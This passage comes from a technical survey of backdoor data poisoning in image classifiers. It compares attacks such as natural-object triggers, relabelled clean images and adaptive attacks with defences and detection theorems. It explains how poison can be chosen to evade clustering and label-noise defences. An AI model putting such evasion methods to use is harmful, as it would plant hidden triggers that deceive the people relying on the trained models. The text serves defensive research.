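The AUROC test is also weaker than the assumption it is meant to check. It shows that poisoned images support one another more than they support clean images, but it doesn't compare the trigger with other features. The search does compare many groups, and its scores separated poisoned from clean images less well, with AUROCs from 74% to 96%. The two lowest, 74% and 80%, were for trigger B. The defence still worked against B, presumably because discarding the top-scoring images left too little poison for the network to learn the trigger.

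### Genuine images with false labels

An attacker who can only change labels must use features already in the images. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for everyday objects that appear alongside many others in the photograph collections ImageNet and Open Images. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of guitars, scarves and motorcycles. If the attacker relabels the pictures that include jeans, jeans become a trigger that anyone could later use by wearing a pair. Models trained on such data behaved like models trained on photographs that researchers had staged to include a trigger.

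*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses a less visible feature, a simple property of the pixels in one corner. The attacker relabels the 5% of training images in which this feature is most pronounced. At test time, the attacker can use images that naturally have the feature or slightly alter others to add it. The table shows how often each kind of image received the target label. Without a backdoor, the rate would be about 10%.

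| Dataset and network | Images with the feature naturally | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 63% | 39% |

Both rates rose with the share of false labels. At 2%, most altered images failed, but images with the natural feature still often worked.

Every image in these training sets is genuine, so a defender who ignores the labels cannot detect the attack. The relabelled images still differ in distribution from clean images as a whole, because the attacker chose the 5% that have the feature. The total variation distance between them and the clean distribution is about 0.95, nearly as large as for images with an ordinary patch added.

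The backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet assigns 90% of clean test images with the feature to the target class. These images make up about 4.5% of the test set, so around 4% of all test images get the wrong label this way, although the network would have misclassified some of them without the backdoor. The study describes the loss of clean accuracy as slight. It leaves the attack's resistance to defences for future work, and notes that heavy data augmentation could disrupt the feature.

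The attacker can reduce this loss by relabelling fewer images, but the network must then learn the feature from fewer examples. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of feature greatly affects this trade-off. They compared their usual method, which picks an easily separable feature, with relabelling the darkest images in CIFAR-10.

| Share of candidate images relabelled | Easily separable feature | Darkness |
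|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 42.9% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 11.4% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 2.9% |

The darkest 0.1% of images are just as rare as the 0.1% with the chosen feature, so rarity doesn't explain the gap. Ease of learning probably explains much of it, but the versions also differed in how they added the feature to test images. With the separable feature, the network learned the backdoor in about 4 passes through the training data, compared with 11 for an ordinary patch. Xu and colleagues warn that their result doesn't rule out every hand-picked feature.

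They also prove a simple bound on attack success:

$$\text{attack success}\ge 1-\delta-\varepsilon$$

Here δ is how often the model fails to give the target label to images like the relabelled ones, and ε is the total variation distance between those images and the triggered test images. If δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time. Both sets of images compared by ε contain the trigger, so the attacker wants ε to be small. The difference between poisoned and clean images affects the bound only through δ, because the model has to learn to tell them apart.

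The feature was easy for the network to learn but hard for most defences to find or remove. Xu and colleagues tried nine defences on CIFAR-10, but none of the four that look for latent clusters in each class. Six left attack success at 100%, and only one reduced it below 70%, to 23.9%. CleanLab, which flags labels that a model gives a low probability, also could not isolate the relabelled images. The model had learned that the feature predicts the target class, so it was at least as confident in these false labels as in many true ones.

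## Backdoor detection as a statistical test

Most of the defences that Xu and colleagues tried failed, but proving that every defence must fail requires a precise definition of the detection problem. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a guessing game. A training set of n examples is equally likely to be clean or poisoned. Examples in a clean set all come from the clean distribution, while those in a poisoned set come from a mixture of the clean and poisoned distributions, with poisoning rate ρ. The detector has to decide which kind of set it has been given, and its risk R is the probability that it is wrong. Guessing at random gives a risk of 50%.

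Each example is an image together with its label, so the distributions are over image-label pairs. The detector only has to decide whether any images are poisoned, which is easier than finding the poisoned ones.

### Four detectors

Pichler and colleagues distinguish four detectors by what each one knows.

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Model detector | The trained model and some extra clean examples |
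| Data detector | The training set and some extra clean examples |
| Clean-distribution detector | The training set and the exact clean distribution |
| Full-knowledge detector | The training set and both exact distributions |

Each detector can do at least as well as those above it in the table. For example, the data detector can train the model itself, and the clean-distribution detector can draw any number of clean examples. A proof that the clean-distribution detector fails therefore also shows that the model and data detectors fail, however many extra clean examples they have.

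If the clean and poisoned distributions are identical, even the full-knowledge detector can do no better than chance, because the training set has the same distribution whichever way the coin falls. A detector that flags 30% of poisoned training sets must also flag 30% of clean ones. It is then wrong about 70% of the poisoned sets and 30% of the clean ones, which averages to 50%. Any other flagging rate gives the same average.

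### How much distance detection requires

Let A be the collection of training sets that the detector calls poisoned. The probability that it is right is

$$1-R=\tfrac12\,P^{n}_{\text{train}}(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P^{n}_{\text{clean}}(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P^{n}_{\text{train}}(A)-P^{n}_{\text{clean}}(A)\big)$$

where $P^n_{\text{train}}$ and $P^n_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of whole training sets with and without poison. The last bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance between these two distributions. The full-knowledge detector reaches this limit by answering "poisoned" whenever the training set is more likely with poison than without.

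Let d be the total variation distance between single clean and poisoned examples. By the mixture formula, the distance between a clean example and an example from the poisoned training set is ρd. Total variation distance is also the smallest probability with which paired draws from two distributions can differ. It is therefore possible to pair the examples of a clean training set with those of a poisoned one so that each pair differs with probability ρd. The two sets are the same unless at least one of the n pairs differs, which has a probability of at most nρd. This gives

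$$R\ge\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,\rho\,n\,d$$

With 50,000 images and 1% poison, ρn is 500, so an error below 5% requires 250d > 0.45, or d > 0.0018. This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions. At that distance, fewer than one of the 50,000 pairs would differ on average. Using the exact probability that no pair differs, $(1-\rho d)^n$, raises the required distance to about 0.0046. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a similar rule, that the number of examples needed to tell two distributions apart is at least proportional to 1 divided by their total variation distance.

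A distance above this minimum does not guarantee detection. Suppose half of all clean examples have some feature, and the poison consists of clean examples that have it. Then d is 0.5. But poisoning 1% of the training set raises the feature's share only from 50% to 50.5%, and this share varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, so the full-knowledge detector would be wrong about 13% of the time.

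But such poison could not plant a dirty-label backdoor in an ideal learner. If an attack succeeds 99% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, the density formula implies that the images the learner switches to the target class make up 99% of the poison and at most 1% of clean images. A clean training set would contain at most about 500 of these images, and a poisoned one about 490 more. Chance varies these counts by only about 30, so a detector with full knowledge would almost never be wrong. If such a backdoor is hard to detect, it must be because the defender lacks some of that knowledge.

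### When the attack is unknown

A defender usually doesn't know the poisoned distribution, so Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector can work against every attacker. They require the distance d between the two distributions to be at least 1 − β, because distributions that merely differ could be too close for anyone to tell apart. With β = 0.001, for example, d must be at least 0.999.

Even this doesn't help. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, a clean-distribution detector that has to work for every allowed pair of distributions can do no better than guess. If there are K possible examples, an error of at most α requires a training set of roughly

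$$n\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta K\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

In the proof, all K examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker draws a secret list of M examples from the clean distribution, then draws all the poison from this list. If the list covers 0.1% of the possible examples, the distance is 0.999. But every example on the list is an ordinary clean one, and the detector doesn't know the list. The only possible clue is that examples from the list may appear more than once, and this becomes unlikely when M is much larger than n². The error for at least one such list is at least

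$$\alpha\ge\tfrac12\,e^{-n^2/(M-n)}$$

With 50,000 training examples and a list of a trillion, this is 49.9%.

The full-knowledge detector would easily detect the poisoning by counting how many examples from the list appear in the training set. A clean set would contain about 50 of them, and a poisoned set about 550. The distance is the same for both detectors, but the other detector doesn't have the list and so can't make this count.

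This limits how far the link between distance and detectability generalises. Tang and colleagues based their measure on the idea that less similar distributions are easier to distinguish. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, goes further and describes task distance as determining detectability. The secret list shows that this isn't true in general, though it may hold for a particular group of attacks and detectors.

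### What follows if there is no overlap

When β is 0, the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap and the lower bound on n disappears. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection is then always possible. This is nearly right for a clean-distribution detector if the number of possible images is finite. The detector can check whether the training set contains any image with zero probability in clean data. It errs only if a poisoned training set contains no poison, so its risk is ½(1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is negligible when the expected number of poisoned images is 500. If pixel values were continuous, however, the secret-list argument would work even at a distance of exactly 1, because a list of separate points has zero probability under a smooth distribution.

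A real defender also doesn't know which images have zero probability. A collection of 1,000 clean photographs leaves out most other clean photographs, so an image's absence from it doesn't show that the image has zero probability. Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, or learning from ordinary examples to recognise those from another source. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that such detection can't be learned in some settings, even when the two distributions don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but shows that detection becomes learnable under further conditions, such as a minimum gap between the two distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove that, where detection is learnable, a data detector with enough clean examples can do almost as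 well as the full-knowledge detector.

### How far the theorem applies to photographs

By the formula above, an error of 10% on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.001 would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. Pichler and colleagues calculate this minimum for eight datasets, and only Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers, is large enough.

These figures depend on the number of possible pixel grids, which has little to do with how hard poisoned images are to find. For MNIST, the minimum is 10⁹⁴² images. It falls to 10¹¹⁶ if each pixel can only be black or white, although the digits remain easy to recognise. The clean distribution in the proof makes every pixel grid equally likely, so nearly all of its images would look like static. Photographs are far more regular, and a detector can use that regularity.

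The poison in the proof consists of ordinary clean examples with their ordinary labels, so a model trained on it has no backdoor to learn. The definition of the problem allows this because it doesn't require the attack to work. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that catches every large difference in distribution, but a defender only needs to detect differences that cause harm.

A small experiment by Pichler and colleagues is more relevant because its attack does change the classifier. The data are 150 points in a plane, labelled 1 or −1. The detector multiplies each point by its label, so that the clean points of both classes form a single cloud, and then tests whether the cloud looks normal along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction moves about half the points and reverses their labels while keeping the distribution along that direction the same. The test gave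 a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise suspicion, although the classifier's boundary had moved. But the clean and poisoned points are about 7 standard deviations apart at right angles to the tested direction, so testing that direction too would have exposed the attack.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues had argued informally. They accept that detection can work in specific cases. *RPP* (2026), for example, guarantees detection of a poisoned sample if the trigger exceeds a certain size and the model's response to it meets a further condition. They also criticise most studies of defences for testing only backdoored models. Their framework treats flagging a clean model as an error equal to missing a backdoor.

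### Poison that has an effect

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that if a poisoning attack works, the poisoned data cannot be exchangeable with clean data. They also prove that a statistical test can detect the difference.

A sequence of random examples is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. Three fair coin tosses in which the second always matches the first are not exchangeable, because heads-heads-tails can occur and heads-tails-heads cannot.

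Their test uses conformal prediction, a method that relies only on exchangeability. It needs a score a(x, y) for how strange the label y is for the image x, which Esfandiari and colleagues compute from the outputs of a trained network. The p-value compares this score with the scores of n reference examples:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{\text{number of examples, including }(x,y)\text{, that score at least }a(x,y)}{n+1}$$

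If the new example is exchangeable with the reference examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A p-value of 5% or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. The prediction set for an image contains every label with a p-value above the chosen threshold.

The defender computes two prediction sets for a test image, one from a dataset known to be clean and one from the suspect dataset, and flags the image if the sets share no labels. For a patched ship, the clean data might give "ship" a p-value of 0.60 and "bird" 0.01, while the poisoned data give "ship" 0.02 and "bird" 0.70. At a threshold of 5%, the first set contains only "ship" and the second only "bird", so the test flags the image.

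For an example that is exchangeable with both datasets, each prediction set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. If the datasets are independent, both sets contain it at least 90.25% of the time, so the test flags at most 9.75% of such examples. Without independence, the limit rises only to 10%. This is a limit on false alarms because it is derived for exchangeable data, although Esfandiari and colleagues treat it as a limit on missed triggers.

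The proof that the test finds effective attacks is short because the paper defines "effective" with the same p-values. An attack is effective on an image if the target label's p-value is below the threshold with the clean data and is the only one above it with the poisoned data. The two prediction sets therefore share no labels. An attack that leaves the model undecided between "ship" and "bird", with "bird" slightly ahead, would succeed in the usual sense but might not count as effective at a 5% threshold.

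### What the test needs and what it found

The experiments compare a clean training set with a poisoned copy of the same set. This could suit an organisation that suspects someone tampered with a once-clean dataset, though if it still has the clean copy, it could compare the files directly or train on that copy. Esfandiari and colleagues say they don't know how much clean data the test requires. The defender also needs an image with the trigger, because the test examines new images, not the training set.

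The experiment used 500 patched and 500 clean images at each poisoning rate. The table uses a threshold of 5%, and "missed" is the share of patched images that the test did not flag.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 missed | GTSRB attack success | GTSRB missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 87.8% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 99.6% | 2.3% |
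| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 99.98% | 1.7% |

The test detected more patched images as the attack became more successful, and it flagged at most 1.6% of clean images. The poisoning rates are lower than they would be in an ordinary attack because the experimenters poisoned a new random selection of images in each pass through the data. At a rate of 0.01%, they poisoned five CIFAR-10 images per pass, which could add up to about 1,000 different images over 200 passes.

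Some detections did not depend on the backdoor. Even with no poison in the training set, the test flagged 9.8% of patched CIFAR-10 images, because no label was plausible for them given the clean data.

Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 runs. At a threshold of 15%, the test missed 9% of the attacks and raised false alarms 3% of the time.

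### Why the two results do not conflict

The impossibility theorem and the detection theorem differ in the attacks they cover and the information available to the defender. Pichler and colleagues include poison that has no effect, and their extra clean examples are independent of the training set. A clean copy of the training set itself would make their problem trivial, since any difference would reveal tampering. A triggered test image also contains information that their detectors for training sets don't receive.

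The impossibility result is consistent with the detection theorem. When the secret list is long enough, the training set in the impossibility proof is almost indistinguishable from independent clean draws. Its poison is therefore nearly exchangeable with clean data, so by the detection theorem it should rarely have an effect.

Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out poison in which each item has the same distribution as a clean one. Their theorem covers poison drawn independently from the clean distribution, because such poison would be exchangeable with clean data. But items can have identical distributions without being exchangeable, as with the copied coin toss. An attacker might use only genuine images but change their order or how often they occur together.

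A later detector, in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), reverses the test for image-text pairs. Its null hypothesis is that a pair is poisoned, and it compares the pair with a reference set of poisoned pairs. If new poisoned pairs are exchangeable with that set, a threshold of 5% lets at most 5% of them escape detection. The guarantee depends on having a representative set of poisoned pairs, which is a strong assumption about the attack.

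### Undetectable or hard to remove

The bound on risk depends on the number of poisoned images as well as their distance from clean ones, so an attacker can become harder to detect by poisoning fewer images. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured what the attacker gives up by doing this. They argue that a backdoor has to be both undetectable and robust, meaning it survives the defender's attempts to repair the model.

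Like the model detector, Lukas and Kerschbaum's defender has the trained model and a small set of trusted images. To repair the model, the defender retrains it on the trusted images, keeping its parameters close to the original ones but pushing its latent representations away from the original ones. To detect a backdoor, the defender searches for a trigger that causes errors in the original model but not in the repaired one. Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detectability by how often a backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

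With 5 patched images in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and its detectability was only 0.56. With 20, it succeeded 99% of the time and its detectability was 0.80. Repairing a model lowered its clean accuracy by about 1 percentage point with 10 poisoned images and by nearly 2 points with 2,000.

The table compares six attacks. The defender's trusted images amount to 1% of the training set, and "success" is the attack success rate after a repair that may reduce accuracy by up to 2 points.

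| Attack | CIFAR-10 detectability | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet detectability | ImageNet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.76 | 3% | 0.97 | 20% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.65 | 0% | 0.95 | 44% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.73 | 0% | 1.00 | 48% |
| Distorted images, correct labels | 0.68 | 1% | 0.55 | 7% |
| Reflections | 0.70 | 3% | 1.00 | 3% |
| Warping | 0.65 | 4% | 0.63 | 2% |

On ImageNet, the three attacks that survived repair best, including both of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, were also among the easiest to detect. When Lukas and Kerschbaum increased the trusted data to 2.5%, none of the six attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time after repair. They found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable.

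They call the trade-off fundamental, but their evidence comes from particular methods of detection and repair. On CIFAR-10, detectability rose little once the attack succeeded almost every time, so an attacker there may be able to gain robustness without becoming much easier to detect. A trigger they designed to resist their own repair method still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, though it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled the model's parameters did better, with at least 75% success after repair and a detectability of at most 0.66.

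### Backdoors written into the weights

When an attacker writes a backdoor directly into a model's weights, the defender has to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, rather than poisoned training sets from clean ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can distinguish its altered classifiers from clean classifiers with random noise added, provided that a well-known statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe. For a restricted class of networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even unlimited computing power would barely help. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data cannot make a trigger cryptographically hard to reconstruct.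 A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could learn the trigger by repeating the attacker's training, but this doesn't settle whether a defender without such examples can detect the backdoor.

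## Detectors that look for the difference elsewhere

The Princeton attacks hid poisoned images from four defences that look for clusters in the last hidden layer, but some difference between poisoned and clean images remained. Later defenders have looked for it in other layers, in how representations affect the prediction, and in how fast the network learns each image, or have compared images with trusted photographs.

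### All the hidden layers at once

Looking for a cluster within one class works best if the attacker puts all the poison there. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker instead relabels each class's triggered images as the next class, so patched ships are labeled "truck" and patched trucks are labeled "airplane". In an untargeted attack, the false labels are random. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran Activation Clustering on 14 attacks of these two kinds on CIFAR-10. The method found less than 1% of the poison each time and flagged about 10% of the clean images.

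They then plotted the representations at five depths of an 18-layer network. For an all-to-all patch attack, poisoned and clean images were clearly separated in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deeper ones. A plausible explanation is that the network has to combine the patch with the image's content to find the label, and the last layers need only the result. For an all-to-all warping attack, the two groups were hard to tell apart in most layers. No single layer reliably separated the groups for every attack.

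FLARE therefore combines the layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations. In each grid, find the activation that is most unusual for that filter, and record how unlikely it is.
3. Join these numbers from all layers into one long list per image, and compress the lists with a method that keeps similar images close together.
4. Cluster the images of all classes together. If the clean images break up into several groups, drop the last layer and try again.
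5. Split the whole training set into two clusters and discard the more stable one.

The fourth step is necessary because the last layers sort images by class, which would otherwise produce a cluster for birds and another for ships. In a test with the warping attack, FLARE wrongly flagged 20% of the clean images without this step and 0% with it.

Stability measures how long a cluster holds together as the clustering program demands more and more closely packed images. If the cluster first appears at density $\lambda_s$ and breaks into smaller ones at density $\lambda_e$, its stability is

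$$\kappa=\lambda_e-\lambda_s$$

FLARE thus assumes that the trigger leaves a common trace in at least some layers, and that this trace makes the poisoned images cluster more tightly than the clean ones.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training set. It found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 21 attacks and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted warping attack. It never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean images. In ten attacks on TinyImageNet, it found at least 93.7% of the poisoned images, with almost no false alarms. On unpoisoned data, a demanding test for a method that always discards one of two clusters, it flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of TinyImageNet.

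FLARE also detected 92.1% of Adap-Patch's poisoned images, with 1.05% false alarms. But Hou and colleagues again poisoned 10% of the data, about 5,000 images instead of Qi and colleagues' 150, so they did not test the attack at its most concealed. On five other attacks, FLARE still worked well when only 2% of the data was poisoned.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, later tested FLARE on three datasets, mostly with 5% poison or less. On average it found 41% of the poison on CIFAR-10, 53% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on TinyImageNet. Against Adap-Blend with 1% poison on CIFAR-10, it found 1% of the poison and flagged 9.9% of the clean images.

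A low poisoning rate does not explain all of these failures. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and Hou and colleagues report close to 100% detection with FLARE at every poisoning rate from 2% to 10%. Yang and colleagues found that, at 5%, FLARE caught 0.9% of SSBA's poisoned images and flagged half the clean ones, which suggests that it discarded the wrong cluster. The two groups may have used different settings, but a method that must choose between two clusters can fail completely when it chooses the wrong one.

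*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also screens for backdoors layer by layer, in response to attacks that leave only subtle anomalies in distance.

### How strongly a representation affects the prediction

A defender who receives only a finished model has no training images to cluster. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still assume that a backdoor makes some latent representations abnormal, but they measure the abnormality by its effect on the prediction instead of by distance.

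Take one representation $l_i$ that the last part of the network, $C$, assigns to class i, and another, $l_j$, that it assigns to class j. Mix the two, gradually increasing the share α of the second. The relative competition score is the smallest share at which the prediction becomes class j:

$$\mathrm{RCS}_{i\to j}=\min\big\{\alpha : C\big((1-\alpha)\,l_i+\alpha\,l_j\big)=j\big\}$$

If "ship" and "bird" have equal influence on the prediction, the score is about 0.5. If adding 20% of a triggered representation is enough to change "ship" to "bird", the score is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues argue that concealment is also detectable from the score, because a trigger that works only on certain images has to lose its influence on the others, which makes its representation unusually weak in those other images.

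The defender has no triggered images from which to calculate this score, so BARBIE constructs representations by optimization. For each class, it finds an ordinary representation that the model assigns to that class, and an extreme one that raises the model's output for that class as far as possible while lowering its outputs for all the others. In a backdoored model, the extreme representation should show the trigger's influence. BARBIE calculates the score for every pair of classes in both directions, then checks the individual scores, their averages, and the differences between the two directions.

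Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 clean and backdoored models, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette and 14 types of attack, including adaptive attacks on latent separability. Compared with seven earlier detectors, BARBIE improved the average detection rate by 11% for clean-label attacks, 17% for triggers that work on any image, 28% for triggers that work on one source class, and 43% for triggers that differ from image to image. It also had lower false-alarm rates than the other detectors.

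They also designed two attacks against BARBIE itself. One makes the representations of triggered images similar to those of clean images, and the other makes the representations of triggered images more varied. They reported that BARBIE resisted both. However, the later clean-label attack *Checkerboard* evaded it. BARBIE flagged only 2% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 models and 7.3% of the clean ones.

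### Training that widens the gap

The defender trains the network, and can do so in a way that makes poisoned images easier to separate. Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, do this with label smoothing, a common technique that makes a network less confident. Instead of requiring a probability of 1 for the labelled class, the defender spreads a small share α over all K classes:

$$y_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

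With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for an image labelled "bird" is 0.91 for "bird" and 0.01 for every other class.

Peng and colleagues show that smoothing adds one term to the ordinary loss. If $f(x)$ is the latent representation and $W_k$ holds the last layer's weights for class k, then

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=L+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle W_y-W_k,\,f(x)\rangle$$

For a given set of weights, the extra term pushes all representations with the same label in one direction, and a larger α pushes them harder. Two groups with the same label but different values of α should therefore move apart. To check this, Peng and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in half and gave one half α = 0.1 and the other α = 0.7. In a plot, each class formed two visible groups, although nothing in the images distinguished the halves. A defender can therefore create clusters rather than rely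 on the attack to produce them.

The difficulty is to give poisoned images a different α without knowing which ones they are. LS2 assumes that the network learns poisoned images faster or slower than clean images with the same label. It measures learning speed by the average margin between the given label and its closest rival during the first T passes through the data. If $A_i$ is this average for image i, then

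$$\alpha_i=\beta\,\frac{A_i-A_{\min}}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}$$

With β = 0.2, the fastest-learned image gets α = 0.2 and the slowest gets 0. On CIFAR-10, the defender sets these values once, after ten passes, then finishes training and applies one of the existing cluster defences.

After ten passes, most dirty-label poison had lower margins than clean images, including the poison from both adaptive attacks. Those attacks include correctly labelled images with the trigger, which hide the poison in the latent representations but also make its false labels harder to learn. Clean-label poison had margins similar to those of clean images in one attack and higher margins in another, so LS2 does not simply discard the images that the network learns most slowly.

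The table shows how much of the poison each defence removed when 150 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. "Uniform" means every image had α = 0.1.

| Defence | Adap-Blend, ordinary training | Uniform | LS2 | Adap-Patch, ordinary training | Uniform | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 5.3% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
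| SCAn | 11.3% | 13.3% | 72.7% | 6.0% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

After LS2 and SPECTRE, both attacks succeeded no more than 2.5% of the time, down from over 70% without a defence. But uniform smoothing alone produced most of SPECTRE's improvement. The theory does not predict this, because uniform smoothing pushes poisoned and clean images equally. The benefit of using learning speed is clearer for a clean-label attack with a faint wave as its trigger. That attack still succeeded 73.3% of the time after uniform smoothing and SPECTRE, but only 0.5% of the time after LS2 and SPECTRE. The rate was also 0.5% after ordinary training and SPECTRE.

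The random-halves experiment also suggests a drawback, which is that clean images the network learns unusually slowly, such as odd or mislabelled ones, may be grouped with the poisoned ones. The main results include clean accuracy but not a false-alarm rate, and all their detection tests use poisoned training sets. With LS2 and SPECTRE, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to 88.6% for Adap-Blend and from 93.4% to 90.5% for Adap-Patch, somewhat more than with SPECTRE alone.

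Peng and colleagues built an attack against their own method by combining the wave trigger, whose poison has nearly normal margins, with the partial training triggers of Adap-Blend. When each training image contained less of the wave, the defences found less poison, but the attack was also weaker. With half the wave in 150 images, the attack succeeded 41.7% of the time without a defence. LS2 and SPECTRE removed 60% of the poison and reduced success to 12.5%. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 83.7% of the time, but SPECTRE alone removed 90% of the poison.

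### Ten trusted images per class

The theorem of Pichler and colleagues implies that, even with trusted images, a defender must assume something about the form of the difference. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) assumes that poisoned images show at least one of two signs. If the backdoor is strong, the network learns it early and the poisoned images lie far from clean ones in the latent representations. If the attacker weakens the backdoor with correctly labelled triggered images, this separation shrinks, but the network then learns the clean images first and can be used to identify the wrong labels on the poisoned images.

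PGRL aims to train a clean network directly on the poisoned data. It first makes five passes through only the trusted images, ten per class, and averages the representations in each class to get a prototype. It then runs two checks during training.

The label check assigns each training image to the class with the most similar prototype and keeps only the images whose given label matches that class. For example, it leaves out a patched ship labelled "bird" if the ship prototype is closest. The assignment must also spread the images roughly evenly over the classes. Without this rule, a poorly trained network can put almost every image in one class. In one test, removing the rule lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 16%.

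The distance check compares each image with the trusted images that have the same label. Images close to a trusted one get a weight of 1, and images far from all the trusted ones get lower weights, down to −1. A negative weight makes the network unlearn the image's label.

These are the results on CIFAR-10, where the third attack adds a faint high-frequency pattern to images without changing their labels.

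| Attack | Poisoning rate | Found by label check alone | Found by distance check alone | Found by both | Clean images flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 1% | 98% | 99% | 2% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 5% | 99% | 100% | 3% |
| Adap-Blend | 5% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 95% | 7% | 86% | 2% |
| Faint pattern, correct labels | 5% | 0% | 91% | 93% | 3% |
| Faint pattern, correct labels | 0.3% | 0% | 97% | 93% | 3% |

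The two checks complement each other, most clearly for Adap-Blend with 0.3% poison. With 5% poison, however, the distance check alone found 99% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images. The results on Imagenette were similar, with false-alarm rates of up to 5%. In all these tests, the trained network's clean accuracy stayed above 90% and the attack success rate below 2%.

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged images are clean. For Adap-Blend with 0.3% poison, PGRL caught about 130 poisoned images but also flagged about 1,000 clean ones. Clean accuracy barely dropped in this test, but it fell to 87% in a test with the patch when PGRL had only one trusted image per class. Guo and colleagues report detection rates only for poisoned training sets.

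An attacker might defeat PGRL with poisoned images that the network learns early but that stay close to the trusted images. The paper announces an adaptive attack on PGRL but reports no results for one.

### What trusted images cannot reproduce

SCR, the method of Yang and colleagues, makes a more detailed comparison with trusted images. Birds in flight and birds on the ground have different representations, so a clean bird can be far from the average bird. SCR therefore builds a separate clean baseline for each suspect image. It takes 30 trusted images with the same label and finds the weighted average of their representations that comes closest to the suspect one:

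$$\min_a\Big\|h-\sum_j a_jh_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\|a\|^2,\qquad a_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j a_j=1$$

Here $h$ is the suspect representation, the $h_j$ are the trusted ones, and λ discourages relying on only a few of them. The part left over is the residual:

$$r=h-\sum_j a_jh_j$$

A large residual alone proves little, because 30 photographs cannot cover every kind of bird. SCR assumes that poison adds something that mixtures of clean images cannot reproduce, and that it moves the poisoned images in a shared direction. For each class, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the residuals, one centred at zero and the other at a shift u:

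$$p(r)=(1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(0,I)+\pi\,\mathcal N(u,I)$$

SCR treats a class as suspicious if its shift is much longer than those of the other classes. It scores images only in suspicious classes, by how far each image's residual extends along u, and flags those that score above a threshold. It sets the threshold by reconstructing each trusted image from the other trusted images and scoring it the same way.

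Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. On each dataset, SCR detected an average of more than 99.7% of the poisoned images. Its false-alarm rates averaged 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively. It removed nothing from the three unpoisoned datasets.

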